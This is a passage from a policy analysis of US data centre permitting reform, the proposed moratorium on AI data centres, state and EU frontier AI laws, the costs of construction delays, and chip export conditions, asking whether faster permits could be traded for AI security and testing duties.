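Some of its largest changes concern lawsuits over environmental reviews. Opponents of a project previously had up to six years to sue and now have 150 days, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). Only people and groups that commented during the public comment period can sue. A court that finds a mistake can send the review back for correction but can no longer cancel the approval and stop construction. This should reduce the risk of delays like those on the Cardinal-Hickory power line.

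The sponsors also wanted to get more power onto the grid. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *How Bipartisan American Affordability & Jobs Act Will Deliver Cheaper Energy* summarises the bill as introduced. The bill would give FERC more authority to approve major power lines between states and let it process applications while the states were still reviewing them. It would also require the Bureau of Land Management to decide on geothermal drilling permits within 60 days.

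Developers won't see all the benefits at once, because federal agencies have until 1 June 2027 to rewrite their procedures. Once a project has its permits, it can keep them unless there are extraordinary circumstances, a violation of law or a court order. That protects a wind farm from a president who dislikes wind power. It would also make it harder for a later government to get developers to accept new safety duties by threatening to revoke their permits.

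The Act appears to contain no condition about AI safety or security. The Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), which is favourable to the bill, divides it into twelve topics. Only one is specifically about data centres, and it covers protecting electricity customers from the centres' costs. The Institute is the main advocate of security duties in exchange for faster AI permits, but it evidently doesn't insist on them in a bill that speeds up permits for everyone.

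Edwards reported that the Sierra Club objected to more fossil fuels and to weaker protection for communities, water and wildlife. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada voted against the bill because it threatened the sovereignty of Native American tribes. Camacho (2026), in *Legal Scholars Raise New Alarms About BAAJA*, criticised the bill's provisions on data centres and community input. These were the main public disputes, and none involved a proposal to add a duty about AI models.

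### What data centres agreed to pay

The conditions that politicians did attach to data centres were about electricity bills. By autumn 2026, 71% of Americans opposed having a data centre near their home, up from 42% a year earlier, according to Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026). A rise in monthly electricity bills is easier for people to notice than the theft of a model's weights, which most would never find out about.

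On 4 March 2026, seven leading technology companies accepted Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They agreed to "build, bring, or buy" the new electricity their data centres needed so that household bills would not rise, according to Must Read Alaska's *Begich Introduces Companion Bill to Meet Data Center Energy Demands*. OpenAI's community compact of November 2026 also dealt with local concerns, including bills and water.

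House members then tried to turn Trump's pledge into law with the Ratepayer Protection Act, which its sponsor said "codifies" the pledge (Broadband Breakfast, *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers' Growing Energy Demands*). Google and Microsoft supported the bill, according to E&E News. The House passed its measure, but Heinrich blocked it in the Senate in September because he thought it didn't go far enough (CBS News, *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*).

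Heinrich got a stronger duty in BAAJA, which directs federal regulators to make large data centres cover their electricity costs and the grid upgrades needed to serve them. Utilities must also report separately how much electricity they sell to data centres, and states can use the revenue to lower other customers' rates. Heinrich's office, citing the consultancy Grid Strategies, estimated that data centres could contribute about $55 billion towards transmission over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under existing policy. The Senate summaries describe a duty to pay for electricity and the grid, which a company could meet without building a power plant. Energy Secretary Chris Wright went further, telling reporters that anyone building a data centre now has to develop power to supply it.

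This is the best evidence against the claim that conditions stop construction. Congress put an expensive duty on data centres into a bill meant to speed up construction, and the bill still passed. The duty probably helped the bill pass, since Whitehouse, one of its Democratic sponsors, promoted it as "a strong, bipartisan whack against an industry run amok". It's too early to know whether the payments will slow any data centres down. Regulators also have long experience dividing up the cost of a power line, which is much easier to measure than the danger from an AI model.

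BAAJA is a bargain between politicians rather than a conditional fast track. Data centre developers owe the payments even if they turn down the faster permits, and pipeline companies get faster permits without owing anything for AI. An AI safety law modelled on it would combine faster permits with a general duty on developers.

The Trump administration has also asked for a conditional fast track in the strict sense. In October 2025, Wright told FERC to speed up grid connections for large users that agreed to cut their consumption when necessary, according to Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat's answer to Trump's ratepayer protection pledge*. In June 2026, FERC declined to take federal control of the connection process, which states have historically controlled. Wright's request shows that the administration does not object in principle to exchanging speed for a commitment. Defenders of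 its policy therefore need to explain why protecting model weights is a worse condition than cutting power use.

Some Republicans would prefer fewer duties even on electricity. In April 2026, Representative Nick Begich of Alaska proposed exempting data centres and manufacturers from federal regulation of their own off-grid power systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Power Rule Exemptions for Data Center Makers Proposed in House* (2026). Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas has a similar bill. They argue that a data centre with no connection to the main grid can't raise its neighbours' bills. Even if they are right about electricity, the argument doesn't apply to AI models, which can cause harm far from the data centre that trained them.

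The duty to pay may also shrink. On the day Trump signed BAAJA, the Senate passed a follow-up bill that would exempt data centres used mainly for internet access, telecommunications and related services. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposed BAAJA, thinks the exemption could cover all cloud services and companies that run AI models for customers, though it acknowledges the effect is uncertain (Johnson, 2026, *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole*). The House was expected to vote on 8 December. If it passes the bill and Earthjustice is right, many AI companies will keep the faster permits and avoid much of the cost that Congress attached to them.

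## The case for settling safety by law first

Trump and the Institute for Progress disagree about security conditions, but both want American data centres to open sooner. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, would stop data centre construction until Congress passes laws to make AI safe. Other critics of the bargain would let construction continue but impose minimum safety duties on every frontier developer, including those that already have all the land and power they need.

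### A freeze until Congress acts

Sanders introduced his plan on 25 March 2026 as the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214). He argued that Congress was "way behind where it should be" in understanding AI and couldn't leave the decisions to a handful of billionaires, according to his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

The bill would cover sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts, roughly the consumption of 15,000 American homes, if they also have liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. It would also cover a smaller site if a company used it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. Connected sites under common control would count as one, so a company couldn't avoid coverage by dividing a campus into small buildings.

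No one could begin or continue building or upgrading such a data centre. But existing ones could keep running, and developers could keep training and releasing models with the chips they already had. The freeze would therefore slow the growth of computing power but would not directly stop the release of a dangerous model.

To end the freeze, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that expressly lifted it and that did all of the following:

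- They would make the federal government review and approve AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and effective and do not threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity".
- They would spread the economic gains from AI to workers and prevent job losses.
- They would ensure that new data centres create union jobs, take no subsidies, and neither raise electricity bills nor harm the environment. Affected communities could refuse them.

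The approval requirement goes much further than Biden's order, which couldn't block a release. But an approval law alone wouldn't lift the moratorium, so someone who cares mainly about AI catastrophes might get that law passed and then wait years for Congress to agree about union jobs, another of the conditions. In practice the conditions are an opening bargaining position, because a later Congress could repeal the moratorium with an ordinary law that met none of them.

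The best argument for a freeze is that it changes who benefits from delay. Currently, a developer that dislikes safety rules benefits when Congress fails to agree on them. Under S. 4214, each month of delay would cause that developer to lose a month of construction, giving it a reason to lobby for a law it could accept. A developer with plenty of computing power might feel less urgency, since the freeze would also hold back its smaller rivals.

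The bill's findings quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will "wipe us out". They also cite the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic as open to a pause or slowdown, though both said this depended on other countries doing the same. Sanders would have the United States stop first and use its chips to put pressure on other countries. From the day the bill became law, the Commerce Department would have to block exports of chips and computers for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws.

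That comparison covers the whole list, so a country would need laws on jobs and electricity bills as well as on approving models. Probably no country would qualify at first, since even the European Union doesn't make developers of general-purpose models wait for government approval. The requirement would make it harder for American companies to build abroad what they couldn't build at home, but it would also cut off close allies.

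### How much of the opposition concerns AI safety

The bill made little progress in its first months. LegisLetter's bill-tracking page, *S. 4214* (2026), showed no cosponsors and no action after the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. In June, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) with nine cosponsors. A week later, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported that a moratorium was not on the agenda of the House committee preparing data centre legislation.

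The bill's prospects improved in November, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Data centres had featured in 41 ballot measures across ten states (Edwards, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*, 2026). On 17 November a group of current and incoming House Democrats called for Congress to pass the bill (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). Frank Pallone, who may chair the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had already threatened a national moratorium unless AI got guardrails (Siegel, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*, 2026). Some Republicans are interested too. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri urged his party to act on a moratorium before it lost its Senate majority (Newsweek, *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?*, 2026).

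Even so, both bills will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump could veto a new version, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The current Congress has moved in the opposite direction by passing the permitting act.

Many supporters of a pause are concerned about energy bills, pollution and secrecy rather than dangerous models. At the November event, Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine complained about energy prices, strain on the grid, and dirty air and water. Senator Raphael Warnock's proposed moratorium in Georgia would exempt projects that don't raise bills, pollute or rely on secret deals, Newsweek reported. The consumer group Public Citizen recommends local pauses until operators disclose details such as their identity and their water and power use (Noel and Pazik, in *Reining in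 Big Tech*).

Local restrictions have multiplied anyway. *Can California Pass A Data Center Moratorium?* (Lansing, 2026) cites a tracker that had counted 28 measures by December 2025 and almost 600 a year later, including regulations as well as moratoria. New York's statewide moratorium lasts a year, whether or not anyone passes an AI safety law. No prominent state or local pause appears to be conditional on such a law.

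Some campaigners are moving closer to Sanders's reasoning. Food & Water Watch, the environmental group that hosted the November event, now describes the advance of AI as a huge threat to democracy and the economy as well as the planet (Schlosberg and Jones, *It’s Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI*, 2026). Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026) promotes a "Limits to AI Act" that aims to curb AI's threats to humanity and nature.

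Still, a coalition that mostly wants lower bills could settle for those alone. If Congress strengthened the permitting act's duty to pay for electricity and gave communities a veto, many supporters of a moratorium would have what they wanted, and Sanders might lose the votes he needs for federal approval of models.

### Duties that already bind developers

A company that turns down the fast track may build models just as dangerous as those of a company that accepts it, so supporters of universal safety duties want a law that covers both. Chemical companies must label hazardous products whether or not they want permission for a new factory, and these supporters would treat frontier AI in much the same way.

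*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, finds that California, New York and Illinois have already passed frontier AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties but takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allow fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

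The European Union's AI Act has bound providers of new general-purpose models since August 2025, including American companies that sell their models in Europe. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" have stricter duties, which the table compares with California's.

| Subject | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
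| Managing risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Testing | Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments when releasing a model | Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report without undue delay |
| Protecting model weights | Describe the protections for unreleased weights | Provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure |
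| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A separate EU Code of Practice lets companies show that they comply with the Act. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) explains that companies that sign it agree to give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework and to let independent evaluators examine their models. They also agree not to market a model whose risks are unacceptable. But the code is voluntary, and each company sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable.

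None of these laws requires developers to get government approval before releasing a model, which may be why they passed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that the toughest state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill stronger than SB 53. Laws that mostly require what careful companies already do can still force careless ones to catch up, but they won't change the careful companies much.

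### The fight over federal pre-emption

Congress could also weaken the state laws by overriding them with federal law, known as pre-emption. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, while leaving them their zoning powers over AI infrastructure (Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*). A state that was worried about AI models but could no longer regulate them might use its zoning powers instead, through moratoria or conditional permits for data centres. Courts would then have to decide whether a zoning condition about AI models counted as regulation of AI development.

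Three federal proposals followed:

- In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). This could include all three state frontier laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).
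- In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues, as described in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing, welcomed its narrower pre-emption in comments collected by Capitol Releases.
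- In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

None of these had become law by early December 2026, so the state laws still stood.

The Institute for Law & AI supports a federal law and called the June draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but it opposed passing the draft without narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers. A week earlier, federal officials had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Fable model, and the institute wanted Congress to deal with such risks openly and by law. A weak federal law that cancelled state laws could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

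### What a bargain would add to the law

The existing laws make it possible to ask how much safety a conditional fast track would add beyond what law or self-interest would produce anyway. The answer depends heavily on which promise the government secures in exchange.

Suppose the developer from the first section promises in its lease to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. If it is large enough for SB 53 to apply, it already has to report them to California's Office of Emergency Services. If it obeys the law, the promise won't change what it does, and the government will have shortened its wait by two years in exchange for a duty the law already imposes.

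The promise could still be useful as a second means of enforcement. SB 53's largest fine is $1 million per violation. On the Institute for Progress's 2025 figures, leaving 100,000 chips idle for six months would waste about $560 million, so the threat of losing the site would be a far stronger deterrent. The lease might also preserve the duty if Congress pre-empted SB 53, and it could require reports to go directly to a federal agency. These benefits are real but much smaller than the benefit of a new duty.

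Now suppose the developer promises to let CAISI test every new model before release. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require this, and the EU's rules don't give American officials access, so the promise adds something the law doesn't provide. How much it adds depends on what the developer would have done voluntarily. If it would have shared four of its next five models with CAISI anyway, the lease adds one round of testing. But the fifth model may be the one it least wanted officials to see, which would make that extra test worth more than the other four.

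Protection of model weights falls somewhere between these cases. A developer could comply with SB 53 by publishing an accurate description of fairly weak security. The European duty to provide "adequate" protection is stronger, but what counts as adequate is open to argument. A lease that required defences against state-backed hackers, with regular government attacks to test them, would go well beyond both. Developers would do some of that work anyway, but the Institute's security conditions probably add more than a promise to publish another safety framework.

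If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the government would no longer need to offer faster permits in exchange for a promise to accept independent audits. Knowing this, a company that hoped to make that trade would have a reason to oppose a law that required audits of everyone. This is one of the better arguments for passing the law before offering the trade.

### AI Now's conditions for public land

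The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the largest technology companies, would prefer Congress to ban data centres on federal land. Failing that, it proposes strict conditions in addition to the local veto described earlier. Public research institutions would have to own and run the data centres and use them for public research. The data centres couldn't support weapons research, predictive policing or immigration enforcement. Their electricity would have to come from new renewable sources at every hour of the day, without gas, oil or nuclear power, and they would have to report to a federal agency every month.

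This falls between a moratorium and a bargain. It allows data centres on public land, but they would have to be public, so a frontier developer couldn't get a site for its own by accepting the terms. The limits on use would prevent some harmful applications, but none of the conditions would require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities or protect its weights, so a public laboratory could meet them all and still have a powerful model stolen.

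The group's conditions for private companies that receive federal support are more useful for designing a conditional fast track. The AI Now Institute's *Conditions* covers tax breaks, loans and expedited permits, and would make every benefit subject to automatic clawback if the company breaks the terms. Independent data would have to confirm compliance. Repeated breaches would end the support and bar the company from getting more.

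The proposal would also make companies disclose who owns, operates and uses each data centre, and apply limits and penalties to the parent company and all its subsidiaries together. That would help close the gap in Biden's order for developers that rent their machines, since officials would at least know who was renting. The proposal doesn't explain how to take back time that a company has already gained. It insists that the conditions shouldn't become an excuse for new subsidies.

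### Whether law can come soon enough

Supporters of a bargain reply that legislation is too slow. None of the three federal AI proposals of 2026 became law that year, while a department can put conditions in its next lease. They argue that getting a company to accept strong security now does more good than passing a better law after someone has stolen the company's model.

But Congress can act quickly. It passed the permitting act, which made far more changes than a basic testing law would need, about nine weeks after its sponsors introduced it. AI safety legislation has lacked agreement, and a bargain would need agreement too, since an administration has to want the conditions. Executive action can also end quickly. Biden's order, with its evaluation agreements, lasted just over six months.

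Another objection to a moratorium is that companies would build abroad, which S. 4214 tries to address by barring chip exports. A simpler objection is that a moratorium has the wrong target. Turner Lee and West, in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, argue for holding companies accountable instead, and officials would learn nothing more from a construction freeze about the models already running in data centers. Sanders would presumably answer that the freeze is meant to bring about that oversight.

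The most persuasive reply is that a bargain can test a duty before Congress imposes it on everyone. If CAISI examined models at a few federal sites for two years, it could learn how long a useful test takes, what access its staff need and how often the results change a release. Legislators could then write a better rule. The CSIS finding gives this some support, since a duty that several companies already accept seems more likely to become law.

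However, the companies in such a trial would be volunteers, and probably the ones that find testing easiest, so their experience would show little about a developer that wanted to hide something. They might also try to keep any law from demanding more than their leases do. It would help to set an end date for the trial and require its results to be published, so that Congress could judge the testing for itself before the leases came up for renewal.

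## Whether governments have enough to offer

A developer will accept a conditional fast track only if the time saved is worth more than the duties cost and the developer can't save as much time another way. Speed is valuable enough to justify expensive security. But the largest AI companies already open sites in under two years without a special federal programme, so governments can save them less time than one would expect from official waiting times.

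### What a month is worth

The Institute for Progress's 2025 figures give a high estimate of the cost of waiting for power. If each H100 chip draws about 875 watts, including cooling and other overheads, one gigawatt can power about 1.1 million of them. At $45,000 of capital per chip, spread over four years, the capital cost is almost $13 billion a year, or about $1.1 billion for every month that the finished site has no power.

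Newer hardware lowers the sum. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that a site with a gigawatt of Nvidia's newer GB200 servers would cost $8.5 billion a year in total. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* attributes $0.9 billion of that to running costs, which leaves about $630 million a month in capital costs. The monthly figure depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful, and would return to about $1 billion if they lasted only three years.

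Both calculations assume that the chips are already in the building. But *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), points out that chips usually arrive at the end of construction. A developer that expects its power to be late can order chips later and may get better ones. In an earlier estimate, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put everything except the computing hardware at $14 billion per gigawatt. If only that part stood idle, the capital cost would be roughly $150 million a month. The Institute's $1.1 billion is therefore an upper bound on the cost of idle capital. It would be more realistic if developers signed long contracts with fixed delivery dates, because the chips might then sit in a warehouse.

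Delaying a data centre also delays its income, though most of that income is still earned eventually. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site with GB200 servers brings in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, which would be nearly $2 billion for a gigawatt. Using a financial model that covers construction, taxes, running costs and twelve years of revenue, they find that a one-year delay lowers the value of the 100-megawatt site by $543 million and a three-month delay lowers it by $178 million. The table multiplies their figures by ten, which is only a rough way to scale them up.

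| What the estimate counts | Cost of one month's delay at one gigawatt | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|
| All capital idle, H100 chips | $1.1 billion | Institute for Progress |
| All capital idle, GB200 servers | $630 million | Epoch AI |
| Only the building and its equipment idle | $150 million | Epoch AI |
| Revenue postponed | Nearly $2 billion | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Fall in the site's lifetime value | $450–590 million | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |

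The last row is the best guide to what a developer would give up for speed, since it includes both the income and the costs that a delay postpones. Its figure may be too low for a frontier developer, which can use an early data centre to train a stronger model and win customers from its rivals. It would be too high if demand for AI fell, because it is based on a price of $10 for an hour on a GB200.

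In the same model, an 18-month delay costs $877 million per 100 megawatts, or $8.8 billion for a gigawatt. So the two years in the opening example are probably worth more than $10 billion.

### What the duties could cost

No one can give a firm price for defending a data centre against the most capable states, since some of the necessary technology doesn't exist yet. It's easier to work out how much a developer could afford to pay.

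In the earlier example of two competing firms, the fast track saved six months and the security work took three, so a firm that accepted opened three months sooner. For a gigawatt of capacity, those three months are worth about $1.8 billion. Suppose the security work also added 10% to the $14 billion cost of the building and its equipment. The firm would pay $1.4 billion and still gain about $400 million. If the work added 15%, it would cost $2.1 billion and the firm would decline.

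Duties that permanently reduce a site's income are much harder to offset with faster access. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that 5% more revenue raises a data centre's lifetime value by about 8.5%. If a loss of revenue has an equally large effect, a duty that permanently cost a site just over 3% of its revenue would cancel the benefit of opening a year early. Strict security could cost that much if, for example, it kept some customers off the machines or slowed repairs. This is a good reason for the government to supply some of the protection itself, as the Institute suggests.

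Safety duties can cost even more, because they apply to a model at every data centre that runs it. If a company with ten large data centres delays a release by a month for testing, it postpones the new model's income at all ten, while the fast track may have sped up only one. The previous model would keep earning in the meantime, so the loss might be modest, but it would recur with every release.

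### Ways around the offer

A fast track saves a developer time only to the extent that it lets the developer open sooner than its next best option would. If the developer in the opening example could open a similar site in Texas in 2028, an offer to open on federal land in 2029 would be worth nothing to it, however slow the ordinary federal review is.

Most developers can build on private land, where a project needs no federal review unless something triggers one. The share of 2026 projects that avoided review is uncertain, but it was probably large. Federal sites contributed little or nothing that year, since the Energy Department's aren't due to operate until the end of 2027. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Epoch AI expected five data centres of a gigawatt or more to come online during the year, each with a different operator. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under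 two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Two years would be fast for a federal environmental review alone, and a developer could build an entire data centre on private land in that time.

Developers can avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site. They expect to do this at about 30% of planned American data centres, according to an analysis by the research firm Cleanview, cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. On-site power can let a data centre open a year or more sooner. OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, got its first permit for gas turbines within two weeks of the application, and its first phase was running about 16 months after construction began.

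Turbines are scarce, though, and power from them usually costs more than power from the grid. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that on-site gas works well for hundreds of megawatts but not for the largest campuses, and that most operators will eventually want a grid connection. Some developers are more optimistic about gas. The Congressional Research Service lists a plan for 4.5 gigawatts of turbines at a single site in Homer City, Pennsylvania. A developer that has its own turbines may still want a faster grid connection, but mainly for cheaper and more reliable power, so the government's offer would be worth much less to it than two years of revenue.

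Developers can also choose a friendlier state. New data centres wait up to seven years for a grid connection in northern Virginia and about three years in California. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical large American project takes 24 months from approval to first operation, but they assume it is in a state like Texas. They say the country builds quickly because developers can pick such places, so friendlier states probably account for most of the large sites that opened quickly in 2026. Many of these sites also use private land and on-site gas, as Abilene does, so the shares attributed to each can't be added together.

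Companies may be finding it harder to build in lightly regulated states. Legislators have proposed blocking new data centres even in Georgia and Oklahoma. If enough states and counties follow New York's example, federal land that is exempt from local zoning will become more valuable, which will make the government's offer more valuable too.

Companies can also avoid a government's conditions by building abroad, but so far they have used this option less. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters, China had 14%, and all other countries together had about a tenth. The United Arab Emirates is the strongest competitor among the ten countries that Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare. A typical project there takes about 22 months, and before the war with Iran they valued a data centre there 3.5% above an American one.

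The war has made the Gulf much less attractive. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. If a long conflict delayed construction by a year and raised insurance and shipping costs, a site in the Emirates would be worth 7.8% less than an American one. Together, the Gulf states generate less than a fifth as much electricity as the United States. The American government can also block this alternative more easily than the domestic ones, because its export rules cover the chips that a Gulf data centre would need.

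Canada, Finland and India are safer alternatives. In the same model, a further year's delay in the United States would put American sites behind all three. A law that imposed duties as expensive as that delay on every American data centre could therefore push some projects abroad. A conditional fast track carries less of that risk, because a company that finds the terms too expensive can decline them and build in Texas. But governments can't demand very much in exchange for the fast track when companies can decline it so easily.

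Other governments are offering speed too. Britain's AI Growth Zones aim to bring grid connections forward by up to five years, and Australia promises priority to data centres that serve its national interests, for example by funding renewable energy. Phillips-Robins and colleagues favour such arrangements and argue that governments able to shorten approvals will have "significant flexibility to shape the bargains they strike". Their suggested criteria include clean energy, local economic benefits and payment for grid upgrades, but not the protection or testing of AI models.

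Governments have the most to offer developers of the very largest sites. A five-gigawatt data centre, the minimum size for the Institute for Progress's Special Compute Zones, would use more power than London does on average. Few private sites could supply that much power quickly, and on-site turbines would struggle to. A developer that can spread its work across several smaller campuses needs the government's help less.

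### Speed for everyone

A government also weakens its offer whenever it speeds up ordinary permits. Congress did this with the December 2026 permitting act, which sets new deadlines for federal projects (Patel, 2026, *Congress Approves Bipartisan Energy Permitting Bill, Sends Measure to Trump*).

Suppose a full environmental review takes four years and an agency offers to finish it in two. If a general reform cuts the ordinary review to three years, the fast track saves only one. By the Carnegie figures, the fast track's value to a one-gigawatt site then falls from more than $10 billion to about $5.4 billion, assuming nothing else delays the site. The agency could try to finish in one year instead, but it can only shorten the review so far.

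Better management of the grid queue has a similar effect. Companies often request connections for projects they may never build, and people in the industry told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that developers drop two-thirds of data centres' requests once they have to pay. Removing those requests would shorten the wait for everyone else, including developers that refuse safety duties.

A government would have to leave ordinary permits slow to protect its leverage, and this would also delay wind farms, power lines and factories that have nothing to do with AI. That is a lot of delay to accept for a better bargaining position, and it may help explain why the Institute for Progress supports the permitting act.

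General reform doesn't remove every shortage, however. If faster permits let more data centres reach construction, more of them will compete for the same turbines and grid connections. Priority for those could become more valuable, even as priority for a permit becomes less so.

### Faster connection in exchange for flexible use

The electricity industry has the closest working model for this bargain. Grid operators plan for the few hours a year when demand is highest, such as the hottest summer afternoons. If a data centre agrees to cut its use in those hours, an operator may be able to connect it without waiting for the extra lines or power plants that the peak would otherwise require. The Southwest Power Pool offers this exchange through its scheme for large users.

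Phillips-Robins and colleagues report an International Energy Agency estimate that the United States and the European Union could accommodate about 110 gigawatts of new data centres if data centres reduced their demand 1% of the time. For comparison, Epoch AI expects AI data centres worldwide to use more than 100 gigawatts by 2030. The agency's estimate covers whole regions, so a site whose local power lines are already full might still have to wait.

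The duty also costs little compared with the reward. One per cent of a year is about 88 hours. A one-gigawatt data centre that shut down completely for that long would lose about $240 million of revenue at the Carnegie study's prices, while opening a year earlier is worth about $5.4 billion. The real loss would probably be smaller, because operators can use batteries, postpone less urgent work or move it to another region. Most other security or safety duties would be harder to offset with an earlier opening.

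Under a 2025 Texas law, SB 6, companies must cut their power use in a shortage whether or not they want a faster connection. Texas offers speed more generally by letting new power plants connect before all the necessary grid upgrades are finished, if they accept limits on their output at busy times. Its grid operator connects such projects in two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the country. Texas remains one of the most attractive states for developers, which suggests that a general duty need not drive them away if it costs them little and the state is otherwise quick.

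Federal officials have moved more cautiously. Energy Secretary Chris Wright's October 2025 proposal would have moved flexible users to the front of the queue, with studies that might take as little as 60 days. Latitude Media described the comments as generally enthusiastic, but FERC declined to require faster connection and left the details to grid operators. Its June 2026 orders apply to users with a peak demand above 50 megawatts that connect to lines above 69 kilovolts, according to the law firm White & Case. In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) cited concerns that the grid wasn't absorbing such users efficiently.

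PJM, Virginia's grid operator, shows how the exchange can work in detail. In December 2025 FERC told it to create new services for data centres that share a site with a power plant. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026) describes three options:

- An interim service lets a data centre draw power before the grid upgrades are complete, but PJM can interrupt the supply until they are.
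- A firm contract guarantees a fixed amount of power from the grid. A one-gigawatt data centre with an 800-megawatt plant beside it might contract for only 200 megawatts.
- A non-firm contract also sets an amount, but PJM can cut it when the grid is under strain.

A data centre that gets most of its power on site may avoid expensive upgrades and long delays by choosing one of the more limited services, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*.

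FERC rejected both PJM's plan to cut power to large users without matching new generation and a proposed interim service, Howland reported. A grid operator that gave priority to developers with well-protected model weights would probably face stronger versions of the same objections about state powers and discrimination, because model security has much less to do with electricity supply than new generation does. In the proposals Howland covered in November, several grid operators returned to flexible use and rules for customers that bring their own power.

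A promise to use less electricity is also unusually easy to check. Transmission line owners must set up new metering and penalties for data centres that share a site with a power plant, according to JD Supra's *FERC's New Order on Data Center Co-Location*. If a site has agreed to drop from 1,000 megawatts to 700 on a hot afternoon, the meter shows within minutes whether it has. No comparable instrument shows whether a developer has tested a model properly or protected its weights from a foreign intelligence service.

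The electricity bargain has another advantage that an AI safety bargain would lack. By cutting its use at peak times, a data centre frees the capacity the grid operator needs to connect it sooner. A promise to test models frees no capacity, so if the operator moved a developer up the queue in exchange for that promise, another customer would have to wait longer.

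## Chips and public computing power granted on conditions

The US government decides who abroad may receive the best American chips, so a data centre company in Abu Dhabi that wants them cannot avoid its terms. An American developer has more choice, since it can build in Texas if it dislikes the terms of a federal lease. Since 2024 the government has offered several groups of foreign buyers easier access to chips in exchange for security duties. These offers are the closest thing to a real test of a conditional fast track for AI.

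### Validated End User status for data centres

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most American controls on exports with both civilian and military uses. It began restricting advanced AI chips in 2022, mainly to keep them from China. A year later it extended the controls to 43 more countries, many of them in the Middle East, as the Institute for Progress notes. Buyers in those countries then needed a licence for their chips.

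A rule in the Federal Register (2024) offered data centres in most of these countries another route. A company that proved it could be trusted would become a Validated End User and receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. China and other countries under a US arms embargo were excluded. For the company in Abu Dhabi, the process would have worked like this:

1. **Application.** The company lists its current and likely customers and any ties to organisations on US blacklists. It describes its guards, staff vetting, cybersecurity and suppliers, and how much computing power each use of the chips needs.
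2. **Assurances.** The government of the United Arab Emirates gives American officials assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology.
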